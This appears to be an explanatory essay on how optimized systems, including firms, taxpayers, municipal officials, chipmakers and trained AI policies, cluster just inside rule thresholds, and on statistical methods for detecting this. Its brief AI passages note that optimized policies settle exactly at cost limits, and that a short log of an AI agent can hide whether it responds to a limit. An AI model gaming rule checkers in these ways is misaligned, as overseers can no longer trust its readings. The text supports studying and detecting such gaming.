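# Evidence that optimized systems cluster just inside rule thresholds

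## What clustering at a limit is and why optimization produces it

French law puts extra duties on companies that reach 50 employees, and far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted staff from payroll records instead, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

The spike in the tax returns is an example of clustering, which means that more cases lie just inside a limit than would lie there without the rule. Economists call it bunching. They first studied it in tax records, and Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) lists later applications to social security, welfare programmes, education, regulation and private-sector prices. The pattern can arise wherever a person, a firm or a trained computer program gains from more of something and is penalized only past a fixed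 point. A cluster alone doesn't show what produced it. The French companies might have stopped hiring at 49, or gone on hiring and written 49 on the form.

### Terms

A threshold, or limit, is the value at which a rule changes what happens to the system it governs. A rule checker is any fixed procedure that decides whether the system met the rule, such as an audit, a laboratory test, a classifier, or a few lines of code. Conduct is what the system does, and the reading is what the checker records of it. In the French case, the conduct is the number of people a company employs, and the reading is the number it reports on its tax return.

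A limit is a binding constraint on a system if the system would exceed it without the limit. A speed limit of 120 kilometres an hour does not bind a lorry that can reach only 90. The lorry has 30 kilometres an hour of slack, which is the unused distance between a system's level and its limit. Slack that someone keeps on purpose, to allow for error and change, is a safety margin.

Limits also differ in what happens when someone crosses them. At a kink, the penalty for each further unit rises. An income tax whose rate goes from 20 to 30 percent at some income takes ten cents more from each dollar above that line and no more from the dollars below it. At a notch, crossing the limit triggers a lump-sum penalty. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of a US tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim half of up to $2,000 in deposits;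 at $30,001 they could claim only a fifth, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600. In one Jerusalem tax zone in 2010, a flat larger than 120 square metres was taxed at a higher rate on its whole area, so crossing that threshold added about 1,682 shekels a year. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two smaller flats side by side and knocked down the wall between them.

The limit can also be a boundary between categories rather than a number. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, which led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches at the back for up to eight passengers.

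### The mechanism with one variable

Suppose that a system's benefit rises with its level up to some preferred level, where it would settle if there were no rule. Suppose also that a rule sets a limit, and that the penalty for exceeding it outweighs any benefit from doing so. A system whose preferred level is below the limit is unaffected. A system whose preferred level is above the limit does best at the limit itself, because its benefit rises until that point and any further increase brings a net loss. Systems that would have gone slightly over the limit therefore end up at the same point as systems that would have gone to double the limit, which produces the cluster.

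A search procedure that keeps whatever scores best also ends up at the limit, without bad faith or even a mind. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for trained policies (a policy is a program's rule for choosing actions). They show that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the cost limit, then every best permitted policy has a cost exactly at that limit.

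Without a limit, the emissions of 1,000 hypothetical plants are spread evenly from 100 to 200 units. When a limit of 150 is set, the 500 plants already below it do not change their emissions. If the other 500 all comply, each emits exactly 150. The lower half still averages 125, the upper half's average falls from 175 to 150, and the average for all the plants falls from 150 to 137.5.

The cluster involves no trick, though an inspector who saw half an industry exactly at the limit might suspect one. No plant is over the limit, total emissions are down by a twelfth, and the plants in the cluster are the ones that made the cuts. The cluster shows only that the limit binds on those 500 plants, not whether 150 was the right number. If harm begins at 140, all 500 plants are above that level, because none of them left a margin below the limit.

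Most real penalties are light enough that some plants pay them. Suppose that a plant loses the square of the distance between its preferred level and its actual one, so that it loses 400 by stopping 20 units short. If any plant above 150 must also pay a fixed fine of 400, the limit is a notch. A plant that prefers 165 would lose only 225 by stopping at 150, so it stops there. A plant that prefers 190 would lose 1,600, so it pays the fine and stays at 190. The loss from stopping equals the fine for a plant that prefers 170, so the 200 plants between 150 and 170 move to 150 and leave that range empty, while the 300 plants above 170 stay where they were.

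If a charge of 40 for each unit above 150 replaces the fine, the limit becomes a kink. The same 200 plants stop at 150, because the next unit is worth less than 40 to them. The other 300 each cut back by 20 units and fill the range from 150 to 180, with no gap.

| Rule at 150 | Plants clustered at 150 | Plants above 150 | Average emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 | 150 |
| Limit that every plant obeys | 500 | None | 137.5 |
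| Fixed fine of 400 | 200 | 300, all above 170 | 148 |
| Charge of 40 per unit over | 200 | 300, from 150 to 180 | 142 |

The fine and the charge produce clusters of the same size, yet the charge cuts average emissions four times as much, so the size of a cluster is a poor guide to how much a rule has achieved. The stretch just above the limit is also informative. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied the Pakistani income tax, which applied each bracket's rate to the taxpayer's whole income and so created notches between brackets. They found clusters below the notches and fewer taxpayers just above them, as the model predicts. The example assumes a known distribution without the rule, but economists working with real data have to estimate that distribution before they can count the excess cases.

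### When the cluster is sharp

A sharp spike forms only if the limit binds, its location is known or learnable, the system can finely control its level, and the penalty begins abruptly.

A limit that does not bind produces no cluster. If the plants' preferred levels had run from 50 to 140, a limit of 150 would have had no effect on the data, however strictly the inspectors enforced it. A cluster is good but imperfect evidence that a limit currently binds, because a cluster can outlast its rule. Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2013), in *Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, studied the US Social Security earnings test, which reduces benefits for people who earn more than a set amount. They found that people kept clustering at that amount after the test stopped applying to them.

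When people don't know about the limit, the cluster shrinks or disappears. Taxpayers with incomes in a range just above each Pakistani notch could have worked less and taken home more by moving down to the notch. Nobody who understood the schedule and was free to adjust should have stayed in that range. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90 percent of the wage earners there, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, did not respond. They calculate that the wage earners' cluster would have been ten times as large if nothing had kept people from responding. Some of the obstacles were practical, such as the difficulty of changing one's hours, but people who had filed returns before were less likely to be in the range, which suggests learning. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) cites a Norwegian estimate that at least 30 percent of this kind of inertia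 came from workers' imperfect knowledge of the tax system.

People can also respond to a rule that differs from the actual one. In South African tax data, Anagol and colleagues found that individuals and small firms treated the lowest kink, where tax is first owed, as if it were a notch. These taxpayers may have misread the schedule, or they may have wanted to avoid the nuisance of paying any tax at all.

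The less precisely people can control a value, the more the cluster spreads out. With perfect control, the model predicts a spike at a single value, which real income data rarely contain. Anagol and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that people choose the best of a limited set of available incomes. Around a kink, this produces a tent shape, with a sharp peak and tails on both sides. Around a notch, it produces a lopsided cluster, with many people below the limit and a few just above it. Small firms that paid a tax practitioner clustered more tightly than those that did not, as one would expect if part of a practitioner's skill is hitting a target.

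Where crossing the limit has severe consequences, coarse control can instead move the whole cluster back from it. If a plant's emissions vary by up to five units above or below its operator's target, the operator has to aim for 145 to be sure of staying within a limit of 150, so emissions cluster around 145 and leave some slack. The optimization method can also produce slack. Fan and colleagues note that standard training methods for constrained problems often settle short of the limit even when the best policy lies on it.

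A gradual penalty, such as a kink in a tax schedule, produces a weak cluster or none. Kleven and Waseem report that earlier studies found clustering only at very sharp and salient kinks, and little even there. A 2008 reform in Pakistan allowed a direct comparison by letting wage earners choose between the old schedule, which had notches, and one with kinks. For anyone minimizing tax, this replaced each notch with two kinks. The clusters at the old notches vanished. Small clusters appeared at some of the new kinks, but they were too small to be statistically significant.

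A missing cluster is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that nobody wanted to go past the limit. It may also mean that many did, but could not tell where the limit was, could not control their results well enough to land just inside it, or had little to lose by crossing it.

### Three ways to get a reading inside the limit

The plants in the example had accurate meters, so the readings matched what the plants actually did. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, originally stated that a regularity in the data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this formulation and then distinguishes several ways the breakdown can happen. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which harder optimization of a proxy stays useful, becomes useless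 or does harm, depending on whether extreme scores come mainly from the true goal or from the proxy's error.

When a rule sets a limit, the risk is that the reading will stop reflecting the system's conduct. The reading stays accurate if the system stops inside the limit, as the plants did. But a system can also falsify the reading or cross the limit undetected.

The French companies are the clearest case of falsifying the reported number. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) reports that a company with 50 employees had to have a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, at a direct cost of tens of thousands of euros for a typical firm. In practice, there were no penalties for a false headcount on the tax form. Workforce size was hard to calculate under the legal definition,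 and unions without a presence in the company could see only the declared figure.

The payroll comparison makes innocent error an unlikely explanation. The share of companies that declared fewer staff than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among companies with 50, by two among companies with 51, and so on, with the declared number always landing on 49. The duties also tracked the declared headcount rather than the real one. The share of companies with a works council rose from around 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared size passed 49.

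In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used the distribution of firm sizes to estimate what the French rules cost the economy. Askenazy and colleagues put the result at 3.4 percent of GDP, and object that such estimates assume companies declare their true size and obey the law. If many companies grew past 50 employees without declaring it, the rules held back less growth than the spike suggests and also protected fewer workers. Tax returns alone could not have settled this, because a company that stopped at 49 and one that grew larger but lied would enter the same figure.

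If a polluter exceeds a limit only when no one is measuring, every recorded reading can be accurate and still show compliance. Some US air-quality monitors run only one day in three, six or twelve, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare days within the one-in-six cycle and found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city risked failing the standard.

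The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring Operating Schedules* (2025) later found a similar gap. Fine-particle pollution was on average about 9 percent higher on days when monitors that run every third day were off, and about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. Of the sites with worse air while their monitors were off, 18 percent would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it once the inspectors adjusted for the gap. The Office of Inspector General adds that its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site, and an average gap cannot identify who, if anyone, timed their emissions. Pollution on unmonitored days also does not have to produce a spike at the limit, because the recorded values can be well below the limit while the air on other days exceeds it.

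## Measuring a cluster: the method developed on tax data

A histogram of incomes can show a hump at a tax threshold. To judge whether the hump is a cluster, researchers have to estimate how incomes would have been distributed without the threshold. Economists call this unobserved distribution the counterfactual. The excess mass is the number of cases near the threshold beyond the number expected under the counterfactual. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used the excess mass at US tax kinks to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates. Researchers have since applied versions of the method to house sales, drug insurance, marathon times and air-pollution records.

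### From a histogram to an elasticity

The analyst sorts taxpayers into equal-width income bins and counts the people in each. Kleven and Waseem used 500-rupee bins in a version of their Pakistani study that forms a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. The analyst then sets aside a window of bins around the threshold, where the rule has distorted the counts, and fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining bins. Inside the window, the curve estimates the counterfactual distribution, and the excess mass is the actual counts minus the curve's values. Raj Chetty and three colleagues introduced this method in a 2011 study of Danish tax records. Saez's original method was simpler and in effect drew a straight line from one edge of the cluster to the other.

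The last step uses the number of extra taxpayers near the kink to estimate how much they reduced their incomes. Suppose the kink is at an income of $50,000, the bins are $500 wide, the curve predicts 1,000 taxpayers per bin, and the window holds 1,500 more taxpayers than the curve predicts. Those 1,500 people would have earned a little more than $50,000 if the tax rate had not risen there. At 1,000 people per $500, their incomes would have been spread over the $750 above the kink. The person who moved furthest therefore reduced their income from $50,750 to $50,000. The others moved less, by about $375 on average.

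Economists usually report the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in income for each one percent change in the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. If that share falls from 0.80 to 0.70 at the threshold, the calculation in logarithms is

ln(50,750 / 50,000) ÷ ln(0.80 / 0.70) = 0.0149 ÷ 0.1335 ≈ 0.11

Ordinary percentages give nearly the same answer, 1.5 divided by 12.5, or 0.12. With an elasticity of 0.11, a 10 percent cut in the share people keep lowers their income by a little over 1 percent.

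This is the elasticity of reported income, so it includes false reporting as well as changes in work. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis concerns Pakistani companies that owed either 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was more. The two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover, and companies clustered there. Changes in production alone could explain that cluster only if output had an elasticity of about 133, which is implausibly high. Misreporting is a far more plausible explanation, because exaggerating costs lowers a company's tax only when the tax is on profit.

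### Choices that change the estimate

Wide bins can merge the cluster with the gap above a notch, and narrow bins hold so few people that chance variation hides the pattern. Bin width made little difference in Pakistan. Round numbers were a bigger problem, because the notches lie at round numbers and self-employed people often report round incomes. About 60 percent of them reported a multiple of 1,000. Without a correction, an analyst would mistake rounding for a response to the tax. Kleven and Waseem first analysed the people who did not round. For the full sample, they compared each notch with equally round incomes where the tax did not change, accounting for whether people rounded their monthly or annual income.

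The choice of window matters more. If it is too narrow, part of the cluster lies outside it and pulls the fitted curve upward, so the excess looks smaller than it is. If it is too wide, the curve must span a long gap, and any error in its height adds up over many bins. In the worked example, if the true counterfactual is 1,000 people per bin, a fitted curve that is 10 percent too high overstates it by 100 people in each bin.

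| Window | Taxpayers in window | Curve's prediction per bin | Excess | Response | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bins | 6,500 | 1,000 (correct) | 1,500 | $750 | 0.11 |
| 5 bins | 6,500 | 1,100 | 1,000 | $455 | 0.07 |
| 10 bins | 11,500 | 1,100 | 500 | $227 | 0.03 |

The same 10 percent error removes about two-fifths of the estimate with the narrower window and more than two-thirds with the wider one.

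Analysts often set the edges of the window by eye. At a notch they can check the upper edge, because everyone who joined the cluster must be missing from the range above it. Kleven and Waseem moved the upper edge outward in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the number of missing people equalled the number of extra ones. This check doesn't work at a kink, because a kink leaves no gap.

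The polynomial is the least secure part of the method. A low-order polynomial may not be flexible enough to match the real distribution, and a high-order one can fit well outside the window but swing widely inside it. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, warns that the curve's height inside the window may depend almost entirely on incomes far from it. Goff also finds a contradiction in the usual way of applying the method to kinks, which assumes that the density of incomes above the threshold is a fixed multiple of what it would have been without the kink. If the same multiple held below the threshold, there could be no cluster. The assumption therefore has to fail exactly at the threshold, although nothing about people's preferences is special there. Goff notes that the method can be repaired, but the repaired version still relies on a polynomial to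 estimate the curve inside the window.

### What the tax records showed

The best-known application is to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-income working families in the United States. A family with two or more children received 40 cents of credit for each extra dollar earned up to the first kink, at $12,060 in 2008 prices, and no more credit for earnings beyond it. Saez found clear clustering at this kink, but only among the self-employed. He also found a cluster at the income where people first owe income tax, but none at any other kink.

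The split between the self-employed and wage earners suggests that people were adjusting the income they reported. Employers report wages to the tax authority, while self-employed people largely report their own income. Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the results. In returns from 1995 to 2004 for families with two or more children, Goff estimates that the excess mass at the kink was 3.1 percent of filers with self-employment income and 0.5 percent of all filers. Saez's straight-line method turns those figures into elasticities of 0.53 and 0.12.

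Chetty and colleagues studied the Danish population from 1994 to 2001. Moving from one tax bracket to the next changed the share of extra income that a worker kept by up to 35 percent, whereas reforms from year to year changed it by 10 percent or less. Larger kinks produced larger elasticities. If the elasticity were a fixed trait of the workers, it should not rise with the kink's size, which the formula already takes into account. The team argued that people have to search for a job with different hours, and few will do that for a small tax saving. On this account, estimates from small kinks understate how much people would respond to a large and lasting change.

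The Pakistani notches allow a more direct measurement of the share of people who do not respond. At an income of 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee cost a self-employed person 12,500 rupees in tax and a wage earner 5,000. Kleven and Waseem counted the people still in the range just above each notch, where earning less would have left them with more money after tax, and divided by the number that the fitted curve predicted. If 800 people remain where the curve predicts 1,000, then 80 percent have not responded, and the cluster is a fifth of the size it would have been if everyone had.

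The data covered about four million returns from 2006 to 2009. At the four upper notches studied for the self-employed, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people expected in a single bin. For wage earners, it was 0.3 to 0.8 times the expected number. The share of self-employed people who had not responded ranged from 51 to 86 percent across the notches and was highest where the clusters were smallest. After the correction for non-response, the clusters at the different notches were almost the same size.

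The elasticities were small even after the correction. For the self-employed, the lower estimates were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 and the upper ones between 0.10 and 0.25, though the result at the 200,000-rupee notch was much less certain. For wage earners, they were generally 0.05 or less. Large clusters can occur despite low elasticities because a notch creates such a strong incentive. A person who cares little about tax rates may still give up some income to avoid a bill for 12,500 rupees.

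The lower estimates rest on the assumption that the share of people who don't respond is the same throughout the income range that the cluster comes from. That share is probably higher among people further up the range, who gain less by moving and so have less reason to overcome any obstacle. The upper estimates use the income at which the gap above the notch closes, which reflects the behaviour of the most responsive people rather than the average.

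### Why many people stay where they are

Some people misunderstand the tax. Pakistani filers entered both their taxable income and the tax they thought they owed, so Kleven and Waseem could see who had miscalculated it. Among self-employed people in the ranges where earning less would have left them with more after tax, roughly 15 to 30 percent had miscalculated, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those in the clustering range. Almost everyone in the costly ranges had left them three years later, but new people kept arriving. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, study the same question for kinks, using administrative tax data.

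Others understand the tax but cannot do much about it. A wage earner with a fixed contract can't easily trim a few hours a week, and changing jobs may be more trouble than the tax saving is worth. The notches for the self-employed cost people 2.5 percent of their gross income, so for the majority who did not respond, the trouble of adjusting or paying attention must have been at least as great as that loss. Chetty's *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* turns this reasoning into a general method. It measures the obstacles by the loss people will tolerate, then calculates the range of underlying elasticities consistent with an observed response.

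Kleven and Waseem treat the obstacle as a fixed cost. A person either incurs it and moves exactly to the notch, or does nothing. Anagol and colleagues instead model people who respond but have limited choices. Someone who would like to earn exactly $50,000 might have to choose between jobs that pay $48,500 and $50,800. A single "lumpiness" parameter, inferred from the spread of the cluster, gives the average distance between the incomes available to a person. Search costs, unpredictable bargaining over pay, or inattention can produce the same pattern, so a diffuse cluster alone does not show which explanation is correct.

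Lumpiness also undermines the standard estimate. People who aim for the threshold and miss it by a wide margin end up outside the window, where the analyst treats them as part of the undistorted distribution. This makes the fitted curve too high and the estimate of excess mass too low. Anagol and colleagues simulated taxpayers with a known elasticity and applied the conventional method, which in some specifications underestimated the elasticity by as much as 50 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, excluded it in more than 90 percent of the simulations.

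Their South African results fit this diagnosis. For small businesses, they estimate elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks and above 1 at the lowest, about twice what the conventional method gives. The conventional method also produced statistically indistinguishable elasticities for firms with and without paid tax practitioners, even though firms with practitioners clustered more tightly, because it uses only the cluster's total size and ignores its shape.

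### The dispute over the unseen distribution

Better curve fitting cannot show how incomes near $50,000 would be distributed without the kink. In the worked example, the estimate of $750 depends on there being 1,000 people per bin just above $50,000 without the kink. If many people would have earned slightly more than $50,000 anyway, and the true figure is 2,000 per bin, the same 1,500 people would come from a stretch of only $375, and the elasticity would be 0.06. With 500 per bin, they would come from a stretch of $1,500, and the elasticity would be 0.22. Tax returns cannot be used to determine which case is correct, because the people in question are all in the cluster and their returns do not show what they would otherwise have earned.

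*On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result. For any distribution of incomes with a cluster at a kink, and any elasticity above zero, some distribution of preferences produces exactly those incomes with that elasticity. The distribution of preferences can be as smooth as the income distribution itself. In the paper's example, which has a kink at $20,000, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all generate the same data. Neither a larger sample nor a smaller kink makes it possible to tell which elasticity is the true one.

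Despite this objection, a cluster at the kink still shows that the elasticity is above zero, provided that nothing else, such as rounding, put people there. If people did not respond to the tax rate at all and their preferences were spread continuously, there would be no cluster. This reasoning requires only that the counterfactual distribution be smooth, while estimating the elasticity requires knowing the distribution's height where nobody can observe it. The evidence that people respond is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular elasticity.

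Notches are more informative than kinks because they leave a gap above the cluster, though the cluster's size is just as ambiguous. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, show that the width of this empty range identifies the elasticity without any assumption about the shape of the distribution of preferences. The result does assume a standard formula for how people trade income against effort, and Blomquist and colleagues stress that it fails without that formula. The gap is also seldom empty in practice, as the Pakistani returns show.

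For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues replace the guess about the curve with weaker assumptions. The analyst can limit how steeply the unseen distribution may rise or fall, which gives a range of elasticities instead of a single figure. The analyst can also use known characteristics of each taxpayer, such as marital status, to leave less of the variation between people unexplained. In their reanalysis of the US tax credit, a conservative limit on steepness gave an elasticity of at least 0.34, compared with 0.43 from the straight-line method. By one standard formula, the best top tax rate is 13 percentage points higher with an elasticity of 0.34 than with 0.43. For married self-employed people, using personal characteristics gave an elasticity of 0.72 instead of 1.10.

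Researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, so Bertanha and colleagues recommend comparing the estimates from all the available methods. The choice of assumption matters little if the estimates barely differ, but if they differ a great deal, each is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

Goff proposes a restriction, which researchers can partly test, that rules out distributions that fall too fast at any point given the number of people above it, or rise too fast given the number below it. Goff collected the published distributions from 27 papers and found the restriction widely supported. A demanding statistical test rejected it in three of the 11 cases concerning individual income, earnings or wealth. A test of the straight-line assumption on the same distributions rejected that assumption in all but one.

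With this restriction, the elasticity of 0.12 for all filers at the US tax credit becomes a range from 0.10 to 0.24, and the 0.53 for people with self-employment income becomes 0.27 to 0.58. Sampling error widens the second range to between 0.09 and 0.82. These ranges also assume that people with similar incomes respond in similar ways. If their responses can differ by up to $4,000, the upper end for the self-employed rises from 0.58 to 0.91. With no limit on the difference, it rises past 21, which is too high to be informative. The lower end stays at 0.27 in both cases, so the data provide much stronger evidence that the self-employed respond noticeably than for any upper limit on their response.

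Small samples create a separate problem. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) studies what happens as a kink shrinks. A smaller kink draws people from a shorter stretch of the unseen distribution, so the analyst has less to guess, but it also leaves fewer people in the cluster. Shrinking the kink to a quarter of its size doubles the sampling error, or quadruples it if a fixed share of people would have been at the threshold anyway, for example because it is a round number. When a sample contains nobody in the cluster, the usual confidence interval shrinks to the single value zero, and an analyst could mistake a lack of data for proof that people don't respond. An analyst could make the same mistake with a short log of an AI agent's behaviour.

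Huang's replacement intervals remain valid even when the cluster is empty, but they can be very wide, and the analyst still has to specify in advance how smooth the unseen distribution is. Huang tested them on simulated taxpayers who hit the threshold exactly, so they do not yet cover the diffuse clusters common in real tax records.

Another remedy is to look at the distribution when the threshold is absent or in a different place. Goff checked the restriction for the US tax credit against incomes from 1974, the year before the credit began, and found no visible cluster at the new kink even in 1975. In Pakistan, companies stopped clustering at a profit rate of 1.43 percent in 2008, the year the government abolished the turnover tax.

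## Showing that the rule caused the cluster: eligibility scores and chip export limits

The timing of the companies' cluster in Pakistan is stronger evidence that the turnover tax caused it than the size of the excess mass is. Cases can cluster near a limit even if the limit didn't cause the cluster. People tend to report round numbers, and governments tend to set round limits. Another rule may use the same threshold, or officials may have chosen the limit after seeing where existing cases clustered.

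If a rule caused a cluster, the cluster should appear once people learn of the limit, move if the limit moves, and be missing where the rule does not apply. Each check can mislead by itself, but a rival explanation that passes all three is much harder to find. For example, a recession may start in the year that a government publishes a rule, and people may keep to an old limit out of habit, as with the Social Security earnings test.

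### McCrary's test for a break at the cutoff

Economists often estimate a programme's effects by comparing people just on either side of its cutoff, which works only if those people did not choose their side. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduces a test for crowding on one side of a cutoff, which can be a sign that people did choose. The paper gives the example of a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients learn of the plan and move to room A, that room becomes crowded.

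The analyst first draws a histogram with narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. The analyst then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two smoothed lines at the cutoff. If the line from below is at 120 people per bin and the line from above is at 80, the estimated break is ln 80 − ln 120, or about −0.41. A significance test then shows whether chance could easily produce a break of that size. The method assumes only that the distribution would have had no jump at the cutoff without the rule, and it doesn't require fitting a curve across a wide window.

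McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives, where no party can control its share of the vote exactly, and found no break at 50 percent. He found strong evidence of a break in votes on bills inside the House, where members can make deals beforehand and see afterwards who kept them.

The test detects an abrupt change in the histogram at the threshold, so it can miss a hump, such as the tent-shaped clusters in South African tax data. It can also miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who mark some students down so that they have to attend summer school and mark an equal number up so that they avoid it. The two groups cancel out, leaving no abrupt change in the histogram. Conventional tests can also perform poorly on values that come in whole steps, such as vote tallies, so the 2016 paper *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression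 Discontinuity Design* proposes a separate test for them.

Even a clear break does not show which rule caused it, or who moved the numbers.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could receive social programmes. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, schooling, income and family members, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied records from municipal interviews conducted between 1994 and 2003, covering about 18 million people in urban areas.

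Municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency gave them the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover plotted the percentage of people at each score and estimated, for each year, how much it dropped at a score of 47. From 1994 to 1997 the drop was never more than 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. It jumped to 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003.

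The cutoff had been in place for years before the break appeared, so it could not have produced the break alone. Officials also had to know how to get a family's score under the cutoff. Before 1998, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Those peaks faded as people learned that they needed a low score and officials learned how to produce one.

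Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. The formula could have caused the break if unusually few sets of answers led to scores just above 47, but among roughly 16 billion possible combinations there is no jump at that point. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but if it had caused the break, the break should also appear in other data. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no break at 47. The municipalities did not simply get better at finding the poor either, since the numbers of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady. A recession or better targeting would also move the whole distribution towards lower scores, rather than create a sharp drop at exactly 47.

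The records also contain evidence of how people changed the scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever lowered them had usually altered the answers and let the program calculate the result. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. In total, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 percent had their interviews after 1997.

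A score of 31 is far below the cutoff. Someone who invents the answers loses nothing by going further below a limit, unlike a factory that has to pay for each extra cut in emissions. The break at 47 therefore reflects only part of the cheating, and an inspector who checked only scores of 45 to 47 would have missed the most blatant case in the country.

The evidence on who altered the scores is weaker. Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians traded low scores for votes, and they find larger breaks where the previous mayoral election was closer. Where competition was one standard deviation higher, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. This pattern appeared in the six months before an election but not in the preceding six months or in the same season a year earlier, which fits their argument. But the main estimate rests on only 132 observations, and the study does not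 rule out that families or interviewers lied. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, in a country of about 40 million. For its second poverty census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret.

### Chips that Nvidia redesigned for China

There are far too few AI chip models for a density test. But Nvidia sold unrestricted versions of its chips in other countries, and these partly show the counterfactual that economists have to estimate for taxpayers.

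In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded a limit on processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. A chip could avoid this requirement by staying under either limit. Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip met both conditions, with a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Within about a month Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance and a link speed of 400 GB/s.

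The A800 was a third below the limit, so a search for products just inside 600 would probably have missed it. But the comparison with the A100 makes the cause clear. Soon after the rule came out, Nvidia changed the one specification that decided whether it needed a licence, and only for the market where the rule applied. The figures don't show why Nvidia went as low as 400. It may have wanted a safety margin, or 400 may have been easier to engineer.

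A year later the government dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the limits on processing. The new rule used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. It also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips in the relevant range, the controls applied from a TPP of 2,400 if the density was at least 1.6, and from a TPP of 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2.

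Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls within these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. If its TPP had been 32 points higher, the H20 would have needed a density below 1.6 to stay outside the controls, which would have required a chip of more than 1,500 square millimetres. Fortune (2025) described the H20 as Nvidia's latest attempt to make a processor that complied with US law.

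While the 2022 rule limited link speed, Nvidia cut it from 900 GB/s in the standard H100 to 400 GB/s in the H800, a version for China. Once the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia put it back to 900 GB/s in the H20, a later Chinese version. Nvidia thus reduced whichever specification the rule limited at the time, which is better evidence that the rule caused the reductions than the 1.3 percent gap between the H20's 2,368 and the limit of 2,400.

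The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but roughly 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3,350. The higher bandwidth suits the H20 to running language models, because generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory.

The government then addressed that gap. Nvidia disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that officials had told it on April 9, 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). Fortune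 reported that in July the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce.

### A limit drawn round an existing chip

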